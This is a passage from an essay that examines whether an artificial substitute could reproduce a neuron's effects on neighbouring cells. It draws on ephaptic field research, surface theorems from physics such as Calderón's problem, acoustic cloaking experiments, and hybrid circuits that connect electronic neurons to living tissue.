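Evidence that fields matter across larger regions of the brain is harder to interpret. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, describe slices of brain tissue in which slow waves crossed a cut up to 400 micrometres wide, too wide for any synapse. They also discuss famous counterevidence from around 1950, when Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt the fields there and found no disruption of vision. Hunt and MacIver reply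 that the fields pervade the whole tissue, so metal at a few sites would not have removed them. They favour the theory that electromagnetic fields are the basis of consciousness, so their more sweeping claims call for caution, but this reply is sensible as far as it goes, since foil between regions would leave the fields between two adjacent cells largely unchanged.

Orenstein (2026) reports in *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment* that a study from MIT's Picower Institute found local electric fields could explain much of the variation in neural activity when an animal or person repeats the same task. This does not establish that the fields cause the variation, because activity and field rise and fall together and each affects the other.

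Fields also complicate Chalmers's picture of a growing silicon region with biochemistry only at its edge. This works for transmitter, which mostly acts close to where a cell releases it. But the combined field of many cells extends over hundreds of micrometres, so even chips several cells in from the edge would have to contribute to the field that the living cells there receive.

### Only the same object has all the same effects

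The strong form of the objection is that only the same physical object can produce all of that object's effects, because any change to it puts its particles in different places, which makes some difference to everything around it. This objection doesn't depend on any particular item in this list.

This argument came up in an online discussion of a proposed proof that artificial neurons would preserve sentience. The proof relied on replacing a neuron with a "functionally identical" unit. One participant objected that this step contains an unstated assumption. Material generally affects how a physical process goes. For example, if you replace a plank in a fire with something other than wood, you get a different process. So anyone who swaps a neuron for a device must be assuming that the remaining differences, such as a difference in mass, "fizzle out" before they affect the brain as a whole.

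The objector claimed only that a proof ought to include the assumption, not that it was false or even hard to justify. The proof's author replied that the device need only fire when the neuron did. He considered the rest noise, and pointed out that people remain sentient through brain damage and powerful drugs. The objector largely agreed, but wanted the device to also match the strength of the cell's electrical effects and its charge between spikes, so that gap junctions and ephaptic coupling would continue as before.

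The point about brain damage shows only that sentience can survive large changes in brain activity. The second step of the replacement argument requires the remaining tissue to behave as it would have without the replacement. A person with a damaged brain is sentient, but her neurons don't fire as they would have without the damage.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, reaches a similar view by considering timing. He denies that a brain can have a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy does something slightly different. In his view, functional similarity comes in degrees, and it is ill-posed to ask exactly how closely a "perfect" duplicate must match the original's timing.

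Taken literally, the strong form of the objection is correct, but it also rules out a silicon chip, a transplanted neuron of the same type, and the same neuron a second later, after its molecules have moved. It even covers effects as small as a typical neuron's gravitational pull on a cell 20 micrometres away, which is about ten trillion times weaker than the Earth's. So the claim that a substitute can match a neuron's boundary behaviour can't mean an exact match in every respect. Anyone defending the claim needs a rule for which differences may be ignored, and has to show that a device can match the neuron in every other respect.

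### Space, speed and quantum detail

In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Ned Block observes that neurons affect one another partly through complex processes such as the slow spread of transmitters into the surrounding fluid, and that many types of molecules flow from cell to cell through gap junctions. Block thinks it may be difficult or impossible to simulate such mechanisms "in real time in a small space". He then sets the difficulty aside and assumes that Chalmers's scenario is possible, because his main disagreement with Chalmers is about experience.

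Of Block's two examples, the slow spread of a transmitter is easier to handle, because it happens outside the cell, in fluid that is still there after the operation. The substitute doesn't have to simulate the spread. It only has to release the right amount at the right place and time, and take up what the neuron would have taken up. Gap junctions are harder because they give the neighbouring cell access to the neuron's interior. The substitute must therefore contain many kinds of molecules at the right concentrations, in about as much space as the neuron had.

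Parra's argument from speed rests mainly on the brain's electromagnetic fields, which he thinks can allow "near-instantaneous information processing". He also thinks that anyone who wants to leave out processes such as ephaptic coupling, or the extremely faint light that cells emit, must show that they don't matter. In his final example, only an actual laser beam can reproduce the full causal behaviour of a laser beam.

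The argument from speed has some force against a computer simulation of a whole brain, which would have to calculate the fields, but much less against a substitute in living tissue. If an electrode on the substitute passes the same current as the neuron's membrane did, the field appears in the surrounding fluid as quickly as before, without being calculated. The device only needs to produce the right current, with a timing error small enough for its neighbours to tolerate.

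The laser example supports the weak form of the objection better than it supports Parra's conclusion. A computer's description of a laser beam won't cut steel, so a device that replaces a laser must emit real light. But lasers made from gases, crystals and semiconductors can produce very similar beams despite having quite different interiors. A neuron's neighbours likewise need real transmitter and real current, but that need doesn't settle what sort of machinery could supply them.

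Parra also warns that a simplified model works only under the conditions it was built for. A fluid simulation that ignores atoms may predict the flow very well, but it won't predict what happens at extreme temperatures or when the fluid meets certain chemicals. The warning applies to neuron substitutes, because a neuron's boundary behaviour includes its response to drugs. A device that matched the neuron perfectly under ordinary conditions but didn't respond to anaesthetics would keep signalling during surgery. Parra's own example is xenon, which he says works much less well as an anaesthetic when its atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property. If so, an exact substitute would need a sensor that could distinguish between the two kinds of xenon. With that sensor, the table could list the two kinds as separate inputs, like any others.

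Mitchell Porter, who once worked for the anaesthesiologist and quantum-consciousness theorist Stuart Hameroff, replied to Parra along these lines. Porter suspects that consciousness depends on fundamental physics, but he wrote that the processes that accompany spikes don't threaten the computational theory of mind, because they only require an emulation "a little more fine-grained" than people used to think necessary. Parra answered that this argument relied heavily on the words "a little more". If consciousness is a physical substance or field, he said, an emulation that leaves out the finest details will lack it, however well the emulation behaves.

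Porter asked whether a device could do what a neuron does. Parra changes the subject by replying that a device might do all of it and still lack experience. If Parra is right, the replacement argument fails at its last step, the claim that experience doesn't change, but its first step may still be true.

Derek Shiller put a related question to Parra. People's beliefs about their own consciousness are large-scale facts about their brains. If consciousness consists of quantum effects, and beliefs about it are sensitive to the truth, those effects must make a rather specific large-scale difference. Shiller saw no obvious mechanism. Parra didn't expect the mechanism to be obvious, and he suggested that quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles with no classical counterpart, might explain how experience is unified.

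Shiller's question also helps decide whether a substitute must reproduce the quantum events inside a neuron. If those events influence what a person believes and reports, they must affect what the neuron does to other cells, since speech requires a chain of cells that ends at the muscles. Their influence is then part of the neuron's boundary behaviour, and a substitute has to reproduce it, at least in its probabilities. If the events never affect other cells, the substitute can leave them out without disturbing the rest of the brain. Entanglement across several neurons would be an exception, because the outputs of one cell might then be correlated with those of another in a way that no description of either cell alone would include. Porter is sympathetic to quantum theories but thinks that evidence for a role of quantum biology in conscious thought is still lacking.

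### What reaches other cells

The best general reply to the strong form of the objection appeared years earlier in *RE: bruno list* (Mazer, 2011), which defended Chalmers's thought experiment against Craig Weinberg on the Everything List, an email discussion group. Mazer's argument starts from the idea that physical influences are local. If we draw an imaginary surface around a neuron, whatever happens inside can affect the outside only through interactions at the surface or through particles and fields that cross it. If a completely different mechanism produces the same interactions, particles and fields at the surface, the neighbouring cells will behave as before. Mazer assumed that entanglement isn't relevant at the scale of neurons.

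He then narrowed the requirement to matching only the traffic that other neurons respond to, whether in their spikes or in the growth and death of their synapses. A substitute must release transmitter, but it can either make the transmitter or draw on a supply that tiny robots refill. It needs no DNA, and Mazer thought it could probably ignore visible light. When Weinberg asked why a brain couldn't detect silicon if an MRI scanner could, Mazer replied that neurons don't look at one another. They respond to transmitters and electric fields, while a scanner picks up properties that no neuron responds to.

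Weinberg denied that a neuron has a boundary of this kind, because neurons both produce transmitters and take them in. He said a substitute could work if it had real ions, real DNA and real sensitivity to real transmitters, but it would then be close to a biological cell. He also pointed out that bodies often reject transplanted tissue, even from other humans.

Transplant rejection is a poor example for Weinberg's purpose. Immune cells respond largely to molecules on the surface of foreign cells, so rejection is another reaction to what is at the boundary. Rejection does show that Mazer's list was too short, because immune cells, astrocytes and blood vessels can also respond to the substitute and then affect the neurons around it.

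Weinberg's point about molecules that enter the neuron is stronger. Mazer wrote mainly about what leaves the neuron, but what a neuron absorbs also affects its neighbours. If a substitute fails to take up transmitter or potassium, more of it reaches them. The locality argument still holds if the substitute matches everything that crosses the surface in either direction. The refillable supply still works for transmitters such as glutamate, which other cells largely clear away, but ions are harder to handle.

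### Ions as a test case

A cell membrane stores about one microcoulomb of electric charge per square centimetre for each volt across it. To raise the voltage of a neuron with 10,000 square micrometres of active membrane by 100 millivolts, about 60 million sodium ions must therefore flow in. About as many potassium ions must flow out to bring it down again. Real spikes move somewhat more ions because the two flows overlap.

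At five spikes a second, the cell loses 300 million potassium ions every second. If it has an interior of 5,000 cubic micrometres, it contains about 4 × 10^11 potassium ions, enough to last roughly 23 minutes. A substitute of the same size could start with the same number of ions, and Mazer's robots could replenish them before they ran out.

But the potassium also accumulates outside the cell. If the cell is surrounded by about 1,000 cubic micrometres of fluid, each spike raises the concentration there by about 0.1 millimolar. With nothing to clear it, 70 spikes would raise the concentration from 3 millimolar to 10, a level seen in seizures, in 14 seconds at five spikes a second. Astrocytes would absorb some of the excess, but they normally hold it only until neurons take it back. So the substitute has to recover its potassium from the fluid. Refilling its supply from another source would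 make the buildup worse.

The substitute must also balance its charge. If it released potassium without taking in sodium, each spike would leave it with a deficit of 60 million positive charges. If it stored charge as the cell did, its voltage would shift by a tenth of a volt per spike, and it would soon be unable to push out more potassium. It therefore has to take in sodium during each spike, then return the sodium and recover the potassium afterwards. In a living cell, a protein pump does this by moving three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for each molecule of ATP it uses. The substitute needs pores or pumps that can distinguish between the two ions, and power to run them.

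Weinberg was therefore right that a substitute must handle real ions, but it doesn't have to be a cell. These calculations don't require its pores to be proteins or to be made using DNA, though any part that wouldn't last long enough for the operation's purpose would need some method of repair.

Ion currents also limit what the table itself can control. The current through an open channel depends on the voltage on both sides of the membrane at that instant, and the outside voltage can change in much less than a millisecond. A table that issued a fixed command once every millisecond would miss those changes. Its makers could use much shorter time steps, but that would make the addresses even longer. Or they could build pores that respond to the voltage directly, as a neuron's channels do, and let the table control only how many are open. Part of the neuron's response would then come from the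 hardware at the membrane rather than from the table.

A bare table fails because it can't move ions. The physical objection doesn't rule out a table connected to stores, pores, pumps and electrodes, because nothing in the list of membrane traffic is clearly beyond such hardware. It is still unknown whether anyone could fit all this hardware into the space of one cell, and how much of the neuron's own workings it would copy.

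## Whether the same outward physics requires the same interior

Objects with very different interiors can have exactly the same effects on their surroundings, which contradicts the strong form of the physical objection, that any change inside an object alters its effects on everything around it. But a theorem supports the objection by showing that, under certain conditions, only one interior fits what happens at the surface. These results concern gravity, currents and waves in general. Physiologists use some of them to locate or calculate electrical activity in living tissue, but applying them to a device that replaces a neuron is an inference.

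### The shell theorem

Newton proved that a spherically symmetric body, one whose density depends only on the distance from its centre, pulls on everything outside it as if all its mass were at the centre. The gravitational pull outside the body is therefore the same whether it is a solid ball, a hollow shell or a single point of the same mass.

For example, take a hollow shell with a radius of 1 metre and a point P that is 2 metres from its centre. The nearest part of the shell is 1 metre from P and the farthest is 3 metres. The gravitational potential at P (the energy per kilogram that the pull gives an object there) depends on the average of 1/s, where s is the distance from P to each piece of the shell. By geometry, the fraction of the shell's surface that lies between s and s + ds from P is s ds/4. The average is therefore

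∫ (1/s)(s/4) ds = ∫ (1/4) ds = 1/2, with s running from 1 to 3.

A point mass at the centre is 2 metres from P, which also gives 1/2. The same calculation works for any point outside the shell, so the potentials and forces agree at every such point. If the shell shrank to half its radius, every particle in it would move, but the pull on anything outside would stay the same. This requires that the body be exactly symmetric, that the force fall with the square of the distance, and that the observer be outside.

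Electric current in a uniform fluid follows the same mathematics. If a point source sends a billionth of an ampere into fluid with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, roughly that of brain tissue, the voltage 20 micrometres away is about 13 microvolts. The voltage there is the same if the current instead flows evenly from the surface of a sphere 10 micrometres in radius, centred where the point source was.

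Current enters a neuron in one place and leaves it in another. A simple model of this is a pair of points, a source and a sink. Suppose one pair carries 1 nanoampere with the points 20 micrometres apart, and another carries 2 nanoamperes with the points 10 micrometres apart. On the line through the points, the two pairs' voltages agree to within one part in a million at 1 centimetre from the midpoint, but at 20 micrometres they are 17.7 and 14.1 microvolts. So two cells could produce indistinguishable voltages at the scalp and still affect a neighbouring cell differently.

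### Helmholtz's currents

In 1853 the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that the electromagnetic field outside a conductor does not in general determine the currents inside it (*Current Density Imaging through Acoustically Encoded Magnetometry*, 2014). He was teaching physiology at the time, and the title of his paper, given in English in Johnson's *Origins of Equivalent Circuits* (2002), mentions "experiments on animal electricity".

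Different currents inside an object can produce the same field outside it, because fields add. A current pattern that produces no outside field can be added to any other pattern without changing outside measurements. *A Minimum Assumption Approach to MEG Sensor Array Design* (2023) gives a standard example, a short current that points directly away from the centre of a spherical conductor and produces no magnetic field outside it. Scalp voltages, according to *Electrical Neuroimaging with Irrotational Sources*, carry no information about a different kind of source, one whose currents run in closed loops. Researchers who record from the scalp therefore have to add assumptions before they can say where in the brain a signal came from.

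A substitute could presumably leave out currents that have no effect outside the neuron's membrane. But a current that is undetectable at the scalp may still affect a neighboring cell.

*Origins of the Equivalent Circuit Concept* recounts that Helmholtz's 1853 paper also contained a result that engineers now name after Léon Charles Thévenin, who published it thirty years later. Any network of batteries and fixed resistors with two terminals behaves, at those terminals, like one battery and one resistor in series. Suppose a box contains a 12-volt battery in series with a 6-ohm resistor, and a 3-ohm resistor connecting the box's two terminals. With nothing attached, the voltage between the terminals is 4 volts. A wire across them carries 2 amperes. A box with a 4-volt battery and a 2-ohm resistor in series gives the same readings, and the two boxes also behave the same at their terminals under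 any other electrical load.

A thermometer can tell the two boxes apart, because with nothing attached, the first produces 16 watts of heat and the second produces none. The theorem guarantees a match only in voltage and current. A neuron's neighbours also respond to heat and chemicals, so a substitute has to match each of these separately.

### Sources on a closed surface

The surface equivalence principle goes further, because it allows the interior to be empty. Augustus Love published a version for electromagnetic waves in 1901. In his version, suitable electric and magnetic currents on an imaginary closed surface replace everything inside it, including the sources of the field. The field outside stays exactly the same, and the field inside becomes zero. In 1936 Sergei Schelkunoff described a version in which a perfect conductor fills the interior. The "magnetic currents" are a mathematical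 device, which engineers can approximate with small loops of ordinary current.

For the slow currents around a neuron, the principle takes a simpler form. If the surrounding fluid is uniform and the cell is the only source, the voltage V at an outside point x is

V(x) = (1/4π) ∮ [ V(y) ∂/∂n (1/|x − y|) − (1/|x − y|) ∂V/∂n (y) ] dS,

where y runs over the closed surface and ∂/∂n is the rate of change in the outward direction. The term with ∂V/∂n describes a layer of current sources on the surface, and the other term a layer of tiny source-sink pairs. Currents from other cells simply add to the result. Kybic, Clerc and colleagues (2005) built a method for calculating scalp voltages on a theorem of this kind. Geselowitz (1967), in *On Bioelectric Potentials in an Inhomogeneous Volume Conductor*, similarly replaced the boundaries between tissues of different conductivity with layers of charge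 or of source-sink pairs.

If electrodes covered the substitute and delivered the right currents, its neighbours would be in the same electric field as before, whatever the electrodes enclosed. But the formula doesn't provide a way for the device to work out which currents are right when the neighbours do something new. A neuron responds to its surroundings, so the substitute has to match a whole set of responses.

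### Calderón's problem

Measuring how a body responds can reveal much more about its interior than measuring a single field. Suppose an experimenter can apply every possible pattern of voltage to a body's surface and measure the resulting current everywhere on that surface. In 1980 the mathematician Alberto Calderón asked whether these measurements determine the conductivity at every point inside.

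Write γ(x) for the conductivity and u(x) for the voltage inside the body. When the experimenter applies the surface voltage φ, u satisfies

div(γ∇u) = 0 inside the body, with u = φ on its surface.

The current leaving each point of the surface is γ ∂u/∂n, up to a sign convention. The Dirichlet-to-Neumann map takes each surface voltage φ to the resulting current, so it completely describes the body's electrical behaviour at its surface under steady voltages.

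In 1987 John Sylvester and Gunther Uhlmann proved that in three or more dimensions the map determines the conductivity, provided that γ is positive, twice differentiable and the same in all directions at each point. Later work relaxed the smoothness condition. *Uniqueness in Calderón's problem for conductivities with unbounded gradient* (Haberman, 2014) allowed conductivities with no limit on their steepness, as long as it is not too large on average. Some such condition seems necessary. *Determining $W^{1,n}$ conductivities for Calderón's problem in $\mathbb{R}^n$* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 preprint from OpenAI that constructs two different, very irregular conductivities that give a three-dimensional ball the same map.

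Calderón's problem gives the strong objection its best support in physics. Under the theorem's conditions, an inert lump whose conductivity differed from the original neuron's anywhere inside would produce a different current at its surface under some pattern of voltage.

Outside those conditions, the conclusion can fail even for inert objects. Three 1-ohm resistors that meet at a central junction have the same effect at their outer ends as a triangle of three 3-ohm resistors, which has no central junction. In both cases, the resistance between any two terminals is 2 ohms. *Inverse problems and invisibility cloaking for FEM models and resistor networks* (2013) gives two six-terminal networks that match in the same way. If a material conducts better in some directions than others, one can distort its interior while holding the surface fixed and adjust the conductivity so that the map doesn't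 change. *A Sharp Regularity Threshold for Uniqueness in Riemannian Calderón-type Problems* (2026) notes that the general problem for such materials is still open in three dimensions when the conductivity is smooth. For irregular conductivities, *Failure of uniqueness in the inverse conductivity problem* (Greenleaf, Lassas and Uhlmann, 2004) constructs many that have the same map as a uniform body.

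The theorem also assumes perfect measurements. *Recovering Sharp Conductivity Features in the Finite-Data Calderón Problem* (2026) describes the problem as highly unstable, meaning that large differences inside can make tiny differences at the surface, and says that a finite set of measurements can't guarantee a unique answer. For example, suppose the core of a uniform conducting ball, out to a tenth of the radius, is replaced with a perfect insulator. If the applied voltage rises steadily from one side of the ball to the other, the current at the surface falls by only 0.15%. For the next finer pattern of voltage, it falls by about 0.002%. A neighbour that couldn't detect a change of 0.15% would be unaffected by the replacement.

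### What power changes

Calderón's equation describes a passive body, in which Ohm's law holds at every point and nothing inside supplies current. A device with a power source and a controller doesn't have to satisfy it.

A copper ball with an insulating coat could give the same results as a ball of salt water in electrical tests from outside, if it had fast and accurate enough electronics. Electrodes on the coat would measure the voltage over the surface, a processor would calculate the current that the salt water would pass, and powered sources would deliver it. The theorem doesn't exclude this machine, because it only excludes a second smooth, passive body with the same responses as the salt water.

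Because the map determines the conductivity, anyone who knew all of the processor's responses could in principle calculate the conductivity it imitates at every point. The processor must therefore contain that information in some form, though no part of it has to conduct like salt water. Similarly, a substitute's memory must distinguish between the histories that matter but can encode them in any form.

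Researchers have designed electrical disguises of this sort. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Open active cloaking and illusion devices for the Laplace equation*, simulated clusters of controlled sources that set the voltages along a boundary to hide an object or make it resemble another. Helfrich-Schkabarenko, Ismail-Zadeh and Sommer (2021), in *Active cloaking and illusion of electric potentials in electrostatics*, extended active cloaking to a conducting medium with two horizontal layers. Neither device had to respond to inputs as complicated as a neuron's.

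### An object made of sound

The clearest working example of an active boundary uses sound. In *Broadband acoustic invisibility and illusions* (2021), Becker, van Manen and colleagues made a ring of loudspeakers scatter sound as a solid disc would, although no disc was there.

The apparatus was a layer of air 2.5 centimetres thick between two plastic plates, so that sound travelled essentially in two dimensions. Two rings of 114 microphones each, with radii of 35.3 and 37.3 centimetres, measured the incoming sound. The small gap between the rings let the system estimate the motion of the air as well as its pressure. Two rings of 18 loudspeakers near the centre could imitate the two kinds of source that the surface principle requires, a layer of simple sources and a layer of paired sources.

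Before the experiment, Becker and colleagues simulated how a rigid disc 12.6 centimetres across would respond to a brief pulse and stored the results. During the experiment, more than 500 programmable chips combined these stored responses with the microphone signals to drive the loudspeakers. The system was given no information in advance about the sound it would receive.

The microphones were about 30 centimetres outside the loudspeakers, which gave the system roughly 870 microseconds before the sound arrived. The prediction took 200 microseconds, leaving 670 for corrections to the hardware and for estimating the air's motion. Becker and colleagues report a working range of more than 3.5 octaves, with an upper limit of 5.9 kilohertz for the imaginary disc. This limit follows from the loudspeakers' average spacing of about 2.9 centimetres, which is half a wavelength at that frequency.

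They found that the scattered sound agreed well with that from a real disc, but gave no overall error for this test. In the reverse test, they used 20 loudspeakers on a real disc to hide it acoustically. This cut the scattered intensity by 8.4 decibels. The result was repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.05 decibels over 46 runs, but about 14% of the intensity remained.

A 2023 follow-up didn't use the simulation. The science writer Mark Buchanan reported that the researchers reproduced the echoes of objects whose acoustic properties they didn't know. Building a lookup table by recording a neuron's responses without understanding the cell would be similar.

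But sound is a much easier case than a neuron. Ordinary sound waves add, so the response to any sound is a sum of responses to pulses. With 228 microphones and 36 loudspeakers, the device needed only about 8,000 stored responses, one for each microphone-loudspeaker pair. A neuron's response to two inputs together often differs from the sum of its responses to each, so its table can't be shortened this way. The imaginary disc also matched the real one only in its effect on sound; it had no weight, and a hand could have passed through it.

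### Limits on every substitute

The surface theorems allow sources of any strength at every point, without accounting for where the power comes from. A real device has to obey further constraints.

Conservation of matter limits how much transmitter the substitute can release. Suppose a neuron fires five times a second and has 1,000 output synapses, a third of which release a packet of 3,000 transmitter molecules at each spike. It releases about 430 billion molecules a day. At roughly the concentration in a neuron's own storage packets, a tenth of a mole per litre, a day's supply would fill 7,000 cubic micrometres, more than the 5,000 of the cell considered earlier. The substitute must therefore recover transmitter, make it, store it in a more concentrated form, or receive it from outside.

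Charge has to balance, just as the potassium ions do. By Gauss's law, the electric field over a closed surface fixes the total charge inside, so an imbalance would change the field at the surface however the interior is arranged.

The replacement also needs a source of energy. A neuron's share of the brain's power is 0.2 billionths of a watt. At that rate, a good lithium battery filling the cell's entire volume would run down in about 17 hours, so a long-lived substitute needs fuel from the blood or power from outside. The acoustic experiment avoided the problems of energy and space because its power supply and most of its electronics could sit outside the region they imitated, whereas a neuron's replacement has living tissue on every side.

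Delay is also more serious at a membrane. Sound is slow enough for distant microphones to detect it before it arrives, but detecting a signal that travels at the speed of light 870 microseconds early would require sensors about 260 kilometres away. The substitute can use the few milliseconds a neuron often takes to spike after an input, but ion currents leave no such margin, so fast hardware at the membrane has to handle them.

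Finally, no device has infinitely many electrodes or perfect accuracy, and the effect of these limits depends on distance from the device's surface. If electrodes 1 micrometre apart leave an error in the voltage that repeats at the same spacing, the error shrinks by a factor of more than 500 at a distance of 1 micrometre from a flat surface, but by only 12% across the 20-nanometre gap of a synapse. Coarse electrodes might therefore be good enough for most of the membrane but not for the synapses.

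### Which internals have to stay

The substitute must contain some of the same substances as the neuron, because other cells physically receive them. These include transmitters, ions, growth factors and the small molecules that pass through gap junctions.

Many other parts of the neuron could be replaced by equivalents. The membrane stores charge, for example, but another thin insulator could too. Other mechanisms could also do the work of the channels and pumps, keep the record of past inputs, and control how much transmitter is released. The energy could come from any supply whose heat and waste the tissue tolerates.

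The substitute does not need the cell's internal skeleton, the positions of particular molecules, or any internal currents whose effects cancel before they reach the membrane. It also needs no DNA, as Mazer said. If the neuron passes packets of RNA to other cells, the substitute needs a supply of that RNA, but not the genes that encode it.

The strong objection is therefore right about some inert objects but wrong as a general claim about powered ones.

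## Artificial neurons that have been connected to living ones

Since the early 1990s, physiologists have connected electronic model neurons to living cells to see how those cells respond. They work with small pieces of nervous tissue, such as a slice of rodent brain or the few neurons that drive a lobster's stomach. Most of the devices imitate only the electrical part of a neuron's boundary behaviour.

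### The dynamic clamp

Much of this work uses the dynamic clamp, a method of making a living cell behave as if it had an ion channel or synapse that it lacks. A fine glass electrode connects the inside of the cell to an amplifier and a computer, which repeat four steps:

1. The amplifier measures the cell's membrane voltage.
2. The computer updates its model of the missing channels, for example how many would be open at that voltage.
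3. The computer calculates the current that would flow through them.
4. The amplifier injects that current into the cell.

*A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance* gives a typical rate of 10,000 repetitions a second or more. At that speed, the cell's voltage changes as if the channels were in its membrane.

A simple case comes from *The background sodium leak channel NALCN is a major controlling factor*, a study of cells in the pituitary gland. The experimenters added a leak current to a cell according to the formula

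I = g(V − E),

where g is the conductance of the missing channels, V is the membrane voltage and E is the voltage at which no net current flows through them, in this case zero. If g is 1 nanosiemens and the cell is at −60 millivolts, the amplifier injects 60 picoamperes of positive current. If the cell rises to −40 millivolts, the current drops to 40 picoamperes, as it would through real channels. A constant injection of 60 picoamperes would push the cell too hard.

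The loop has to be fast because a neuron's voltage can climb by 200 millivolts per millisecond during a spike. If the loop repeats 10,000 times a second, the voltage can change by 20 millivolts between measurements. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* describes a system for retinal cells that updates every 25 microseconds, which reduces the possible change to 5 millivolts.

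Some dynamic clamp programs save time during an experiment by using a small lookup table to find the fraction of channels that would open at each voltage, instead of calculating it. A table that covers 150 millivolts in steps of 0.1 has only 1,500 rows. It can be this small because the program looks up values by voltage alone and keeps track of the cell's past in a few variables that it updates at every step.

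The injected current has the right size and timing but usually consists of the wrong ions. Experimenters often fill the electrode with potassium salt solution, so when they imitate a sodium channel, very little sodium enters the cell. The current also enters at one point, usually the cell body, whereas real channels and synapses are spread over the whole cell.

### From a channel to a whole cell

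The same loop can connect a living neuron to a complete model neuron in what physiologists call a hybrid circuit. The computer calculates the model's voltage as well as the current to inject. When the model spikes, the computer injects the living cell with the current that a synapse would have produced, and when the living cell spikes, the computer applies a simulated synaptic current to the model.

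In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992) used a real-time signal-processing board to connect model neurons to living ones. According to *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* (Pinto, Varona and colleagues, 2000), that group's model neuron had three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel. At different times it replaced three different types of neuron in a crustacean stomach circuit, and the hybrid circuit reproduced many aspects of the normal rhythm.

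In a circuit like this, the electrode sits inside the neighbouring cell and delivers the current that the cell's receptors would have let through. The model therefore stands in for the missing neuron, its transmitter and the neighbour's receptors. A drug that blocks those receptors would block a real neuron's signal but not the electrode's current. The method also requires an electrode in every cell the neuron used to signal to, which is practical for two or three neighbours but not for thousands.

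### An electronic neuron in a lobster

The best-known hybrid circuit uses the California spiny lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach. Fourteen of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves food from the stomach into the rest of the gut. Gap junctions connect the AB neuron to two PD neurons, and together these three cells set the pace.

In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues replaced the AB neuron with an electronic one and connected it to the two PD neurons, which they had isolated from the rest of the circuit. The electronic neuron was an analog circuit whose voltages follow three equations:

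dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the membrane voltage, y is a fast current, z is a slow current and I is a constant input. The other letters are fixed numbers. In the circuit that Pinto and colleagues describe, μ is about 0.002, so z changes hundreds of times more slowly than y. During a burst of spikes, z builds up until it stops the firing, then declines until the next burst begins.

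These equations have no separate terms for the neuron's channels. The team's university reported that the researchers needed to control only three variables, rather than the hundreds involved in the cell's detailed biology (UCSD, 1999). The circuit's parts cost $7.50.

When the researchers removed crucial neurons from the ganglion, its rhythm became abnormal, and adding the electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm. Selverston and colleagues (2000), in *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, also report that electronic neurons restored patterns that removing key cells had disabled. UCSD presented this as the first time artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network, but Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues had done it seven years earlier. *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system interconnecting an olivary neuron* (1991) describes an even earlier experiment, which connected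 a neuron in a brain slice to four electronic oscillators. Pinto and colleagues say that this connection ran only from the oscillators to the neuron, but according to the 1991 paper's abstract, it ran both ways.

Pinto and colleagues then coupled a version of the electronic neuron with a fourth, even slower variable to a single PD neuron. This time the AB neuron and the other PD neuron were still alive and connected. One electrode in the PD neuron recorded its voltage, and another injected current in proportion to the difference between that voltage and the electronic neuron's. The electronic neuron received the same current with the opposite sign.

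Without this coupling, the electronic and living neurons burst independently. With it, their bursts lined up, but the spikes within each burst did not. Two identical electronic neurons also aligned only their bursts at moderate coupling, and matched spike for spike only when the coupling was stronger, so the mismatched spikes don't necessarily mean that the model was poor.

The electronic neuron reproduced the current through a gap junction but not the passage of molecules. In the intact ganglion, the AB neuron also inhibits other cells by releasing glutamate, which the electronic neuron could not do. An adjustable amplifier also had to reshape the electronic neuron's voltage, because living neurons in the same circuit can differ considerably in the relative height of their spikes.

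UCSD described the next step as gradually replacing each of the neurons with an electronic one, which would be a small-scale version of the neuron replacement thought experiment. But the later experiment by Pinto and colleagues still used only one electronic neuron.

### What a simple substitute can lose

Other hybrid circuits reveal features of living cells that a simple substitute might lack. *Frequency regulation demonstrated by coupling a model and a biological neuron* (2001) describes a living pacemaker cell and a model cell that inhibited each other. When both synapses weakened with use, the pair could settle into either of two stable rhythms. The living cell's own properties controlled one rhythm, and the strength of the weakening synapses controlled the other. If a substitute produced the right spikes but its synapses had fixed strength, the pair would probably no longer have two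 stable rhythms.

A living cell's rhythm also drifts. In *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*, slow random changes in that rhythm shifted the cell's timing relative to the model neuron connected to it, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. If a substitute kept perfect time, its neighbours would lose this source of variation.

An artificial connection can affect behaviour too. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai and colleagues cut about half of the connections between two types of neuron that sea slugs use for swimming. The damage impaired some animals much more than others, depending on the strength of their remaining connections. The researchers could change the severity of the impairment by adding computer-generated synapses between the neurons.

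In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. Signals in both directions between them produced stable, persistent oscillations. However, the chip imitated a whole rhythm-generating circuit, so the result provides little evidence about replacing a single cell.

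### A model cell in the thalamus

The thalamus relays information from the senses to the cortex. Its relay neurons excite cells in a neighbouring region, the reticular nucleus, which inhibit the relay neurons in return. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) rebuilt this loop by connecting living relay neurons in brain slices to model inhibitory cells. They simulated the input from the eye and could set the strength of the inhibition, which would be hard in an all-living circuit.

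With weak inhibition, the relay neurons' spikes followed the simulated visual input fairly closely. When inhibition exceeded a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate and their spikes no longer tracked the input. Le Masson and colleagues compare this to sleep, when the senses largely lose their influence on the cortex. Noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, made the spikes follow the input more closely, as weaker inhibition did.

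The experiment is good evidence that a model cell can do a neuron's electrical job in a feedback loop. But the model had no receptors, so noradrenaline could act directly only on the living half of the circuit. If noradrenaline would normally have changed the inhibitory cells too, the experimenters would have had to program that change into the model.

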